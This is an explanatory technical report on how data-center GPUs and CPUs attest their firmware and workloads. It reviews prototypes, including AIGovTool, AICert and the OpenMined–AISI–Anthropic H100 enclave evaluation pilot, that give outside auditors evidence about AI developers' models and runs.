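# Prototype demonstrations of third-party attestation on current data-center GPUs

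## How a GPU attests itself, and to whom

Attestation lets a computing device prove to a remote party what it is and what software it has loaded. The device signs a statement about itself with a key that its owner cannot extract, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. Phones and server processors could do this years before graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models. Nvidia's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first GPU to offer attestation as part of a full security mode. Nvidia opened that mode to early users in July 2023 and to everyone in February 2024, according to the release history in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The later Blackwell and Rubin generations also offer it (Red Hat, 2026).

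Nvidia built GPU attestation for cloud customers. A bank that rents a GPU, for example, sends its data to a machine in someone else's building, where an administrator could ordinarily read it. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, conference slides from Nvidia and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) promise security "Even When Processing on Computers You Do Not Own". Since then, a handful of groups have tried to provide the same kind of signature to evaluators, auditors, regulators or the public. These outside parties neither operate the machine nor pay for time on it, and they want to learn something about what its owner does with it.

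*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard names for the roles in attestation. The attester is the device that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against known-good values. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by releasing a decryption key or accepting a claim of compliance. One organization can fill more than one role. When a customer rents an H100, the GPU is the attester, Nvidia usually runs the verifier, and the customer is the relying party.

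### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 to 64 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file changes the whole string, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who holds only the hash of a model's weights can therefore check later whether a file contains exactly those weights. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware, software or configuration, which the device records as it loads that piece.

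A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact text, but not that the text is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The signer may need a certificate too, and so on up a chain that ends in a root certificate, which its own holder signs. The person checking the chain has to get the root from a source they already trust, since anyone can make a self-signed certificate.

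### From the fused key to the result

Nvidia has published few details of how the chip does this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 by instrumenting Nvidia's drivers and comparing what they saw with the company's patents.

The chain of trust begins in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterward. Nvidia keeps the matching public key and issues a device certificate for it.

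When the GPU powers up, it first runs code in read-only memory, which no update can alter. Each boot stage then checks Nvidia's signature on the next stage before running it, a process called secure boot that keeps out unsigned firmware. The GPU also hashes what it loads, which is called measured boot. The hashes matter because an old firmware version with a known vulnerability still has a valid Nvidia signature, and only its hash distinguishes it from the current version.

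During boot, the chip also derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the fused secret and measurements of its early firmware. A GPU that boots different early firmware therefore gets a different attestation key. The chip uses its fused identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key, then signs its reports with the attestation key.

A verifier first collects the certificate chain, which on an H100 has five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate. The driver, the host software that operates the GPU, supplies the other three, ending with Nvidia's root certificate. Since a compromised driver could supply a fake root, the verifier discards it and uses its own copy. It then verifies every signature in the chain and checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

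The verifier then picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU with the request for a report. The GPU puts the nonce into the report before signing it. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, load something else, and later hand over the saved report.

The signed report holds 64 measurement records and metadata that identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The verifier uses those version numbers to download two lists of reference values from Nvidia, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS. Nvidia signs both lists. The verifier compares the measurements with these values and fails the GPU if any measurement doesn't match. A mismatch can have causes other than an attack. For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* documents a known fault in which the record at index 9 fails to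 match on its machines.

Either an Nvidia cloud service or a local verifier can check a GPU's attestation evidence. The cloud service, Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), does all the checking and returns a signed token, which a relying party can check without understanding GPU internals. Nvidia runs NRAS inside its own attested enclave and collects the unique identity of each GPU it checks, which could matter to an AI developer that doesn't want its supplier to know which chips are under audit. The local verifier runs on the customer's side. Nvidia offers it for sites cut off from the internet, but warns that stored revocation data may be out of date. With local checking, Nvidia no longer decides whether a GPU passes, but it still supplies the reference values, revocation lists and root certificate.

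Intel (2026), whose attestation service can call NRAS, publishes a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, the result lists the hardware model, a unique identifier, and the driver and VBIOS versions. It also shows that secure boot is on, debugging is disabled, the nonce matches and the measurement comparison succeeded. A single true-or-false value for the whole set appears above these details, and it is the field most relying parties will read.

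### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe a security setting called confidential mode. The GPU can boot with it on, off, or in a developer variant that turns the protections off for performance profiling. The host machine chooses the setting, and a change takes effect only after a reset, which wipes the GPU's memory. The attestation report records which of the three is active. With the mode on, hardware firewalls keep the host out of most of the GPU's memory and control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the entire 16-megabyte register window from the host. With the mode on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned other values, and Nvidia has not explained what those fields do.

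A GPU's confidential mode can't protect a workload by itself. The GPU executes whatever the driver sends it, and on an ordinary server the administrator controls the driver. The administrator could read the data before it reached the GPU, or substitute another program, and the GPU would still produce valid reports about its own firmware. Nvidia therefore also requires a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts and keeps the host from accessing. Nvidia's *Attestation* page lists this as the first prerequisite for attesting a GPU. Recent AMD processors provide such machines through SEV-SNP, and recent Intel processors through TDX. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on keys with the GPU, and encrypts everything that travels between them.

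On Hopper, the arrangement can cover one GPU or, in a special mode for certain air-cooled servers, all eight GPUs in the server, but traffic between the eight is then unencrypted. Blackwell's eight-GPU mode encrypts that traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper documented both eight-GPU modes in 2025, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that current GPUs do not yet support confidential workloads across several chips. These modes cover the GPUs in one server, not clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips.

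The CPU produces its own attestation. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes the Intel version. When the virtual machine starts, a protected module on the CPU hashes the virtual machine's initial contents. Later boot stages add their own measurements to running registers. A small enclave on the host then signs the collected values with a key that Intel has certified, and the signed result is called a quote. The quote also includes 64 bytes that software inside the virtual machine can fill with any data.

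Composite attestation combines the CPU's evidence with the GPU's. In Intel's service, a client inside the virtual machine gathers a quote from the CPU and reports from up to eight GPUs. The service checks the quote, forwards the GPU reports to NRAS, and includes the signed response from NRAS in its own signed token. In Microsoft's 2023 design for Azure, an agent in the virtual machine instead added the GPU's measurements to the registers of a virtual security chip whose key the CPU had attested. In both designs, the CPU side gathers and presents the GPU's evidence. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, explicitly states that the CPU is the trust anchor.

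Putting two valid reports in one envelope does not prove that they describe the same machine, because an operator could pair a clean CPU quote from one server with a clean GPU report from another. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel(r) Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, includes a field that tells the relying party whether the components are provably bound to each other, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft also limits a composite result to the moment of collection, so an operator who attaches another GPU afterward has to attest everything again.

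### What the GPU's report leaves out

The measurements Nvidia lists all describe the GPU: its fixed hardware configuration, its firmware, the state of its hardware after initialization, some settings that change while it runs, and the small programs that the driver loads onto its internal controllers. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries that a verifier can return for each device, and none of them names a user's program, an AI model or a dataset.

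The "driver" measurement in the reference values covers the firmware that the driver puts on the GPU, but not the driver itself, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* In the thread, a developer describes compiling and loading a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver and being surprised that the GPU still passed attestation. Only the CPU's measurement of the virtual machine can expose a modified driver. This is probably the most useful fact about GPU attestation for an outside party, because the driver decides what the GPU does and the machine's owner is well placed to alter it.

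| Fact | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Genuine Nvidia chip, its model and unique identity | GPU report |
| GPU firmware versions | GPU report |
| Confidential mode, secure boot, debug setting | GPU report |
| Operating system and Nvidia kernel driver | CPU report |
| The program | CPU report, if the virtual machine's image includes it or software there hashes it |
| Model weights, inputs and outputs | CPU report, only if software in the virtual machine hashes them |
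| Location of the machine, its owner, other chips on the site, earlier workloads | Neither |

Location belongs in the last row because attestation of a confidential virtual machine certifies what code is running but not where it runs, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### An example: did program P run on model M?

Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that program P, such as a test for dangerous capabilities, ran on model M, whose weights the developer keeps secret. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system to attest to claims like this using an Intel TDX processor and an H100 GPU. It would work as follows in a somewhat simplified version where the auditor makes the request directly.

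1. The auditor sends a random challenge, *c*.
2. The developer starts a confidential virtual machine from a software image that the auditor has already examined. The CPU hashes the image. Part of the image is a measuring program.
3. Software in the virtual machine attests the GPU and keeps the resulting token, *T*.
4. The measuring program hashes P, the weights of M and the test questions X. It runs P on M, using the GPU, and hashes the output Y.
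5. The measuring program combines everything into one digest and places it in the 64 free bytes of the CPU's report:

$$d = H\big(c \,\|\, H(P) \,\|\, H(M) \,\|\, H(X) \,\|\, H(Y) \,\|\, T\big)$$

Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The CPU side signs the report, which includes *d*. The developer sends the auditor the signed quote, the output, the GPU token and the hash of M. The auditor recomputes *d* and compares it with the value in the quote, without ever seeing the weights. Each step in the argument depends on a signature by a particular key.

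| Link | What carries it |
|---|---|
| The GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip | Nvidia's signature on the device identity certificate |
| The attestation key belongs to that GPU | The fused identity key's signature on the attestation certificate |
| The GPU has known firmware and is in confidential mode | The attestation key's signature on the report, and Nvidia's on the reference values |
| The virtual machine started from the examined image | The signature on the CPU's quote, by a key that Intel certified |
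| P, M, X, Y and the GPU token belong to one run and answer *c* | The same signature on the quote, which covers *d* |
| M is the model that the developer offers to the public | No hardware signature |

Everything specific to AI in this table depends on the CPU's signature, and Nvidia's keys do not sign P or M. The CPU signs *d* as 64 uninterpreted bytes. An auditor can treat those bytes as a statement about P and M only after reading the measuring program's code, and only if the auditor knows that this code produced them.

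The image also has to keep the developer's own staff out while the test runs. Schambach and colleagues describe how an administrator of Kubernetes, software that many data centers use to manage their machines, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user. Doing so would not change the startup measurement. Their remedy is to release decryption keys only to an application that has itself passed attestation, and to disable memory dumps in the virtual machine's operating system.

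No chip can close the gap in the last row. A matching hash shows that the tested weights are identical to another file with that hash. Someone still has to establish that the developer serves this file to its users, which could be done by publishing the hash in advance or by attesting the serving machines too. Ordinary customers of the large AI companies can't use the second method. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, examined four vendors' interfaces and found that none exposes the GPUs' confidential mode to its users.

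### Checking the owner instead of the cloud

A cloud customer who attests a rented GPU is in a strong position. The customer wrote or chose the program and built the virtual machine's image, and so already has the right hashes. The secrets are the customer's own, and if the attestation fails, the customer can withhold the data and lose little. The cloud company also has a reputation to protect and a contract to honor. Rezabek (2026) observes that in a conventional cloud, the same party typically provides the hardware, manages the host machine and operates the confidential virtual machine, or else the separate parties have commercial agreements backed by legal recourse.

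When an outside party audits a developer, the developer typically owns or rents the machine, writes the program, builds the image and collects the evidence. The auditor has to get the correct hashes from the developer and then verify that the hashed software does what the developer says it does. The secrets also belong to the developer, so the auditor can't apply pressure by withholding data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes a related distinction. It focuses on confidential computing as a way for several parties to pool information for one agreed purpose, and notes that the more common use is hiding work from a cloud provider.

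The owner also chooses which machines to attest. The host decides whether a GPU boots in confidential mode, and a valid attestation from one server gives no information about other servers. This is enough for a customer, who only cares about the rented machine. A regulator who wants to rule out a forbidden training run, however, needs evidence about every machine that could have carried it out, and attestation alone provides evidence only about machines whose owner volunteers it. The owner also has time to take the hardware apart, and Nvidia's design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

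Six projects or groups of projects since 2023 have gone beyond proposals. They qualify as cases because somebody built a working prototype around evidence from data-center hardware, meant that evidence for an outside party, and published enough about the work for others to examine it:

- proofs of concept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the security company Mithril Security
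- a pilot by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic
- Google DeepMind's evaluation of one of its Gemini models, in which the evaluator could not see the weights and the developer could not see the questions
- an inspection of a model's internals on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs by the think tank Pour Demain
- several systems that issue audit certificates for outsiders to check later
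- several attempts to establish where a GPU is.

Some of these demonstrations use only CPU attestation, with no GPU signature. They are weaker evidence about accelerators, but the missing signature matters less for evidence about programs and models, because the CPU's signature covers those even when a GPU also attests.

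## Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security: first proofs of concept, 2023–2024

The earliest nonprofit prototypes came from the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a Paris startup that had been writing software for enclaves since 2021. They released AIGovTool in November 2023 and AICert in July 2024, neither of which collected evidence from a GPU. AIGovTool lets the owner of an AI model lease it to someone who runs it on their own machine, and limit how much they use it. AICert issues a certificate that ties a fine-tuned model to the code and data behind it.

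### AIGovTool: leasing a model without handing over the weights

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes how a custodian, who owns a powerful model, could lease it to a borrower, who wants to run it on their own infrastructure. Normally the custodian would have to send the weights, and the borrower could secretly copy them. Under the lease, the borrower can't read the weights, and the custodian gets a reliable count of the borrower's usage and can shut the model off. The institute imagines the United States leasing advanced models to allied countries this way. Since the borrower operates the machine, the custodian is the outside party who needs evidence about the machine.

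AIGovTool runs on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX is older than the confidential virtual machines that GPUs need and protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The processor hashes the program as it loads and can attest to the hash. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes the workflow, which runs roughly as follows.

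1. The custodian supplies the enclave software, with no model in it, and starts a server of its own. The custodian also sets a budget, which is the number of queries the user may make.
2. The borrower launches the enclave, which connects to the custodian's server and presents its attestation.
3. The custodian's server checks that the enclave is genuine and has loaded the expected code. The same exchange gives the server and the enclave a shared encryption key that nobody else holds.
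4. The custodian's server encrypts the weights with that key and sends them.
5. A user sends a query. If there is budget left, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer.
6. When the budget runs out, the enclave asks the custodian's server for more, and the custodian agrees or refuses.

The custodian can switch the model off by shutting down its own server, because the enclave requests approval from that server before each query. The borrower can't remove this check, because an altered program would have a different hash and would never receive the weights. Restarting the enclave shouldn't get around the check either, since the enclave starts up empty and must get the weights from the custodian again. However, the borrower also loses use of the model whenever the custodian's server fails.

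Mithril calls the budget a compute budget, but it counts requests. This made little difference in the demonstration because COVIDNet, a model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, uses about the same amount of computation for each image. A request to a language model might produce one word or several thousand, so a lease for a language model would need a finer unit.

Only the custodian checks the enclave in this design. A regulator who wanted to know how much the borrower had used the model would have to trust the custodian's records or run the server in the custodian's place.

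The budget and the off-switch both depend on the weights staying secret. The borrower has the hardware in their own building, and if they extracted the weights once, they could run the model on another machine without limits. The institute acknowledges that certain hardware attacks still need mitigation. The demonstration did not cover the hardest case, a hostile borrower with physical access, because Mithril's instructions are for trying the tool on SGX machines rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where such a borrower has no physical access.

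Mithril built AIGovTool on BlindAI, its earlier software for running models in SGX. The security company Quarkslab audited BlindAI in 2023 and found no vulnerabilities, according to Millet's *Mithril Security Summer Update*. The auditors, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi, studied known attacks on SGX, defined a threat model and then tested the software. The audit covered BlindAI but not the budget or the off-switch.

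### AICert: a certificate for a fine-tuned model

AICert addresses a different problem, which is that a developer who publishes training code and data can't prove that a particular set of weights came from them. Two training runs with the same code and data can produce different weights, and repeating a large run just to check it would cost too much. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) concludes that a trusted system has to record the training as it happens. It calls the resulting document a Secure AI Bill of Materials, after the lists of components that software companies compile for their products. The document contains hashes of the inputs and the finished weights, and a figure for the computation used.

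The record relies on a trusted platform module (TPM), which is ordinarily a small security chip on a server's motherboard. A TPM has a set of registers and a signing key. Software can't write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend the register with a new item *x*:

$$\text{register}_{\text{new}} = H\big(\text{register}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(x)\big)$$

The final value depends on all the items and their order, so a program that loads late can't erase the traces of an earlier one. On request, the TPM signs the registers' contents in a quote, much as Intel's CPUs do.

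The developer starts the process with one command. AICert then rents a virtual machine on Azure, boots it from a fixed operating system image that anyone can inspect, and downloads the base model and the dataset. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source program, and blocks Axolotl's network access during training so that it can't fetch another model or more data. The registers fill during these steps, as Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* and the project's code repository explain.

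| Register | What AICert records there | How a verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Firmware of the virtual machine | The software compares it with known values |
| 4 | Operating system kernel and startup files | The software compares it with known values |
| 12 and 13 | Kernel options and extensions, which must stay at zero | The software compares them with known values |
| 15 | Certificate of the server that runs the job | By hand |
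| 14 | Base model, dataset and other inputs | By hand |
| 8 | Outputs of the training, including the weights | By hand |

The entries in registers 8 and 14 come from AICert's own server program, so a verifier has to trust or read the operating system image first.

The configuration file must name exact versions of the model and dataset. The sample file identifies them with SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers produced two different files with the same hash in 2017. This is a weakness when the developer under scrutiny also prepared the dataset.

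### Who signs the certificate

AICert requires users to trust the cloud provider, although Aguirre and Millet write that modern hardware makes it possible to certify training "without relying on a trusted third party". They describe TPMs as specialized hardware, but AICert's TPM is virtual, a program that imitates the chip. The cloud provider runs it in its hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* accordingly lists the provider among the parties that users have to trust. Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), who built a virtual TPM that runs inside an enclave instead, point out that ordinary virtual TPMs conflict with confidential computing because the customer has to trust the provider.

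Microsoft could therefore, in principle, forge an AICert certificate without breaking any hardware. That may be acceptable when a small company rents a machine and Microsoft has no interest in the result. But the certificate would be no use to an auditor of a model that Microsoft trained itself, or that a developer trained in its own data center.

The virtual TPM also leaves the machine's memory unencrypted. In *Choosing your GPU stack to deploy Confidential AI*, Millet says that someone who controls the hypervisor could copy the memory, and recommends the approach only to people who trust their cloud provider. Millet also says Mithril chose Azure for a related product on the same operating system because Microsoft was willing to supply a root certificate that anyone could use to check a quote. Some other clouds gave the necessary key only to the owner of the virtual machine, so the developer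 could check a quote but an outside auditor could not.

### What a third party could verify

Someone with an AICert certificate can check that the quote comes from an Azure TPM and that the virtual machine booted the published image. If they also have the weights, they can hash them and compare the hash with the certificate. They can check the base model and the dataset the same way, and the dataset is available to them because AICert accepts only data that is publicly available online. Mithril Security also suggested storing the certificates on a public ledger.

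According to Mithril's technical overview, AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, and somebody else has to examine the content of both. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off), but the certificate alone can't establish either. They list detecting poisoned models and datasets as unfinished work.

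Even a thorough review of the fine-tuning data would not cover the base model. The sample configuration starts from TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The certificate identifies the release of TinyLlama the developer used, but not the text TinyLlama was trained on. Any copyrighted material or backdoor in the base model may well survive the fine-tuning, and the certificate would not reveal it.

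The figure for computation has a similar weakness. AICert takes it from the training software's own estimate. Mithril argues that this is more accurate than multiplying the GPU's maximum speed by the length of the run, and for an honest developer it probably is. But no chip measures or signs the number, and it covers only the fine-tuning, so it falls well short of proving training compute.

### The GPU was outside the attested boundary

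AIGovTool used no GPU at all. The enclave ran on a third-generation Intel Xeon processor, and SGX works only on CPUs.

By default, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), the project's code repository, selects an Azure machine with an Nvidia A100. The A100, from the generation before the H100, has no confidential mode. The repository's list of measured components contains no GPU firmware, GPU identity or GPU settings, although Aguirre and Millet write that TPMs can secure computer systems "including GPUs". The sample values for registers 1, 2 and 3 are also identical to one another, which suggests that they describe no particular device. The virtual TPM works with any GPU because it requires no evidence from the GPU, though Millet presents this compatibility as an advantage.

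An AICert certificate would therefore look the same if the GPU had modified firmware, or if the cloud provider had swapped it for another of the same kind. Neither project provides evidence of which accelerator did the work or what state it was in. They did test software around the signature, including a server that releases weights only after attestation and a program that records hashes before and after training. Both could in principle work with a confidential GPU.

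Mithril left the GPU out for a practical reason. Millet recalls that no Nvidia GPU with a confidential computing option was available when the company redesigned its software for GPUs in 2023, so it used virtual TPMs as a workaround. By the time the AICert article appeared, the H100's confidential mode was open to everyone, and Aguirre and Millet named Azure's confidential GPUs as the first thing they would add. Adding them would still not have been simple. Millet reports that most clouds exposed only some of the attestation features of AMD's and Intel's processors, and that on some clouds customers still had to use the provider's own attestation protocol and trust the provider.

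### Speed, and the claim about existing hardware

Neither project published speed measurements. The institute cites performance as one reason AIGovTool was not ready to deploy. AICert's documentation claims "no slowdown" during training, which is plausible because the TPM only records hashes at the beginning and end and encrypts nothing in between. Millet says the H100's confidential mode usually reduces throughput by less than 5%, but neither prototype used that hardware. The sample job is also small, with about 2,000 training examples, and Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* still lists "single and multi-GPU support" as a future feature.

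In the AIGovTool announcement, the institute argued that many such governance measures could work on "existing and widely deployed hardware", and that this answered the objection that compute governance can't be enforced without intrusive surveillance. It named the H100 and Intel's processors as having the necessary features. It also acknowledged that the security of these measures needs testing and improvement for some scenarios. The AICert article says that no third party had audited the tool and that its robustness was untested.

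The prototypes show only that an existing CPU can enforce a lease on a small model, provided the borrower can't defeat SGX, and that a cloud provider can vouch for a small fine-tuning job. The institute based its statement about the H100 on the chip's specifications, because neither project had tried the chip.

### What became of the software

In the summer of 2024, Millet planned to make AIGovTool work with GPUs by the end of the year and to add confidential fine-tuning to AICert within twelve months. The public repositories show no sign of either. Mithril last changed AIGovTool's code on November 30, 2023, the day of the announcement, according to an April 2025 copy of the repository's records (Mithril Security, 2023). Records from May 2025 show that AICert was last changed in June 2024, a month before the article that introduced it. Mithril has also stopped maintaining BlindAI.

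RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an appendix to a security guide, lists AICert among commercial off-the-shelf products, but adds that it was still under development as of August 2025 and that readers should not use it in production. The wording closely follows the warning in Mithril's repository, so it is weak evidence that anyone was still working on the tool. By August 2025, H Company, a French developer of AI agents, had bought Mithril, according to Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025).

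Other groups have since adopted the idea of a signed bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* (2026), for example, describes an open-source platform that automatically generates one for each model it trains. The platform is the root of trust, so readers of the document must trust it, much as AICert's users had to trust Azure.

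## OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic: an H100 pilot, 2024

In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot that, unlike Mithril's tools, collected evidence from a GPU. It worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They tested a language model inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100, using a set-up meant to hide the model's weights from AISI and the test questions from Anthropic. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (November 2024), Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues call the pilot the first practical test, to their knowledge, of H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation across two organizations. Staff from all three partners co-wrote the post, so it is the participants' own account.

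The pilot grew out of OpenMined's earlier agreement to build infrastructure for safety research with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that became AISI.

### Two sides with something to hide

An outside evaluation usually puts either the evaluator's questions or the developer's model at risk. If the evaluator sends questions through the developer's own interface, the developer can record them and later train on them. Some developers promise certain customers to keep no data, but an evaluator may have no way to check. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, cite ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose makers tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. If the developer instead hands over the weights, it risks losing a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

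Bucknall and colleagues define this as a mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information that the owner needs from the evaluator. $P_E$ and $R_E$ are the same two sets for the evaluator. The problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

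The model weights clearly belong in the first overlap. The test questions belong in the second, though less obviously, because a developer has no legitimate need to read them. But the developer does want assurance that the evaluator will stay within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch everything the evaluator does, which would reveal the questions. The pilot avoided this by separating the test's code from its data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could read the code that fed questions to the model, but not the questions.

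### Two servers and an enclave

AISI and Anthropic each set up a small Kubernetes cluster and installed a Datasite on it. A Datasite is a server for private data or models. It is part of PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software that lets people compute on data they can't see. The Datasite holds a mock version of each private asset alongside the real one. OpenMined's *Datasite Server* describes a mock as identical in structure to the real asset, with randomized values. For example, a mock question set would have the same columns as the real one, filled with invented text.

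The third machine was the enclave, a confidential container on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A container is a program packaged with the other software it needs. The enclave ran on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP and an H100, and had its own copy of PySyft. Microsoft opened this pairing of processor and GPU to early users in November 2023 (*Preview*, 2023). Hande (*General Availability*, 2024) announced its full release on September 24, 2024, and recommended it for small and medium-sized models.

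The three machines also had to be able to reach one another. One party requested each connection, both parties approved it, and each changed its firewall rules to let the other in. OpenMined's later list of practical obstacles begins with how to do such work without opening new holes in a firewall.

PySyft's approval process was in use before the enclave pilot. Beers and Toner recount that in 2023 outside researchers used it to study the recommendation algorithm of the French video platform Dailymotion. The researchers wrote code against mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real records. Dailymotion's own server was sufficient because the researchers brought no secrets of their own. AISI needed to bring a private dataset, so the pilot needed a machine that neither side could look into.

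### From mock assets to a result

The pilot followed these steps, as Trask and colleagues describe them.

1. Anthropic puts the model on its Datasite, and AISI puts the questions on its own. Each adds a mock version.
2. A researcher from either organization examines the mocks and writes the evaluation code in Python, using the mocks to test it.
3. The researcher submits the code with a set of policies, which specify how and under what conditions it may use the real assets.
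4. Both organizations review the code, the policies and the settings for the run. PySyft checks the enclave's integrity automatically. Either organization can also check for itself through Microsoft's and Nvidia's attestation services, and compare the reported values with those it expects.
5. Both organizations sign the code and approve the run.
6. The researcher starts the run. PySyft ties the enclave to this project, and the Datasites send the real model and questions to it over an encrypted channel.
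7. The enclave runs the code and releases the results only to authorized people. In the pilot, that meant the researcher who had started the run.
8. The enclave deletes any remaining data and shuts down.

A shared log records every action in the project, and both organizations can read it.

The policies in step 3 limit what an approval covers. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two basic ones. An exact-match policy ties the code to one named asset, so code approved for a harmless dataset cannot be run on a sensitive one. An execute-once policy makes the approval expire after a single run. Otherwise, a researcher could repeat an approved query and piece together more information than the owner meant to give. The policies implement a framework called structured transparency, which specifies what must stay hidden and what others must be able to verify, for both inputs and outputs, and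 who may change those rules.

Most of the protection still comes from people reading the code. An enclave runs whatever code both sides have approved, so if that code copied part of the weights into the results, the enclave would release them. The pilot did not restrict the evaluation code, which could import outside Python packages, so a careful reviewer would have to read those packages as well as the researcher's own few lines.

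Testing on mock data can confirm that code works, but it may not indicate what result the code will give on real data. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, a tutorial on code review, a data owner runs a researcher's breast cancer classifier on mock data and gets 59% accuracy on the test cases, then runs it on the real data and gets 97%. The data owner can look at the real result before approving its release. Neither AISI nor Anthropic could have done this alone in the pilot, because neither had both the model and the questions.

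### Public stand-ins for private assets

The pilot used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, in place of one of Anthropic's private models. In place of a confidential test, it used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a dataset of biology questions and answers. Both the model and the dataset were publicly available, and the evaluation was small enough to run on a laptop.

The pilot tested the software and the approval process, as intended, but put no confidential assets at risk. Anthropic's security staff did not have to decide whether a valuable model could leave the company's own servers, and AISI did not have to decide whether to trust an enclave with questions about subjects such as biological weapons. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main milestone, in which two organizations rely on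 enclaves to protect confidential assets. OpenMined dates that milestone to Google DeepMind's evaluation of a Gemini model in 2026.

### Where the 28 minutes went

The participants carried out the process on a call with everyone present. Trask and colleagues timed it.

| Part of the process | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, discussing and approving the computation | 26 min 52 s | 96% |
| Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the results | 1 min 11 s | 4% |
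| Total | 28 min 3 s | 100% |

Trask and colleagues consider the 71 seconds uninteresting because ordinary engineering could shorten them. The other 27 minutes are harder to shorten because, before anything can run, people at two organizations have to understand the same code, decide what it might reveal and satisfy themselves that the enclave is sound. A faster chip does not speed up this work. Trask and colleagues therefore present the pilot's main result as a baseline for procedure and call for research into avoiding what they round to a "30 minute governance process".

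However, the proportions can't be generalized to larger evaluations, because asking GPT-2 five questions takes almost no computing. If the same discussion had preceded a two-hour run, it would have taken up about 18% of the total. Beers and Toner write that the pilot's own evaluation took "under two hours" once the assets were in the enclave. That is technically consistent with OpenMined's figure of 71 seconds but gives a very different impression. OpenMined's figure is first-hand and more precise.

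The absolute figure is more useful than the percentage, but it is probably a minimum because it comes from a single run with public assets and everyone already on the call. Trask and colleagues list three things to assess: how far the participants trusted the set-up, how much time and effort it took, and how long each organization needed to get internal approval for the pilot. They publish a number only for time and effort. Internal approval could easily have taken weeks, and it may well be the larger obstacle for a government body and an AI company.

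Some other evidence suggests that people are the bottleneck, though it also comes from OpenMined. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023 with AI labs, nonprofits, policy advisers and academics. It concludes that the main sources of friction were "not computational, but interpretive and organizational". Even when the enclave worked as intended, people struggled to interpret its low-level guarantees and were unsure how the software would enforce their policies. The designer tried voting screens for approving or rejecting a computation, and a simplified progress view for people without technical training.

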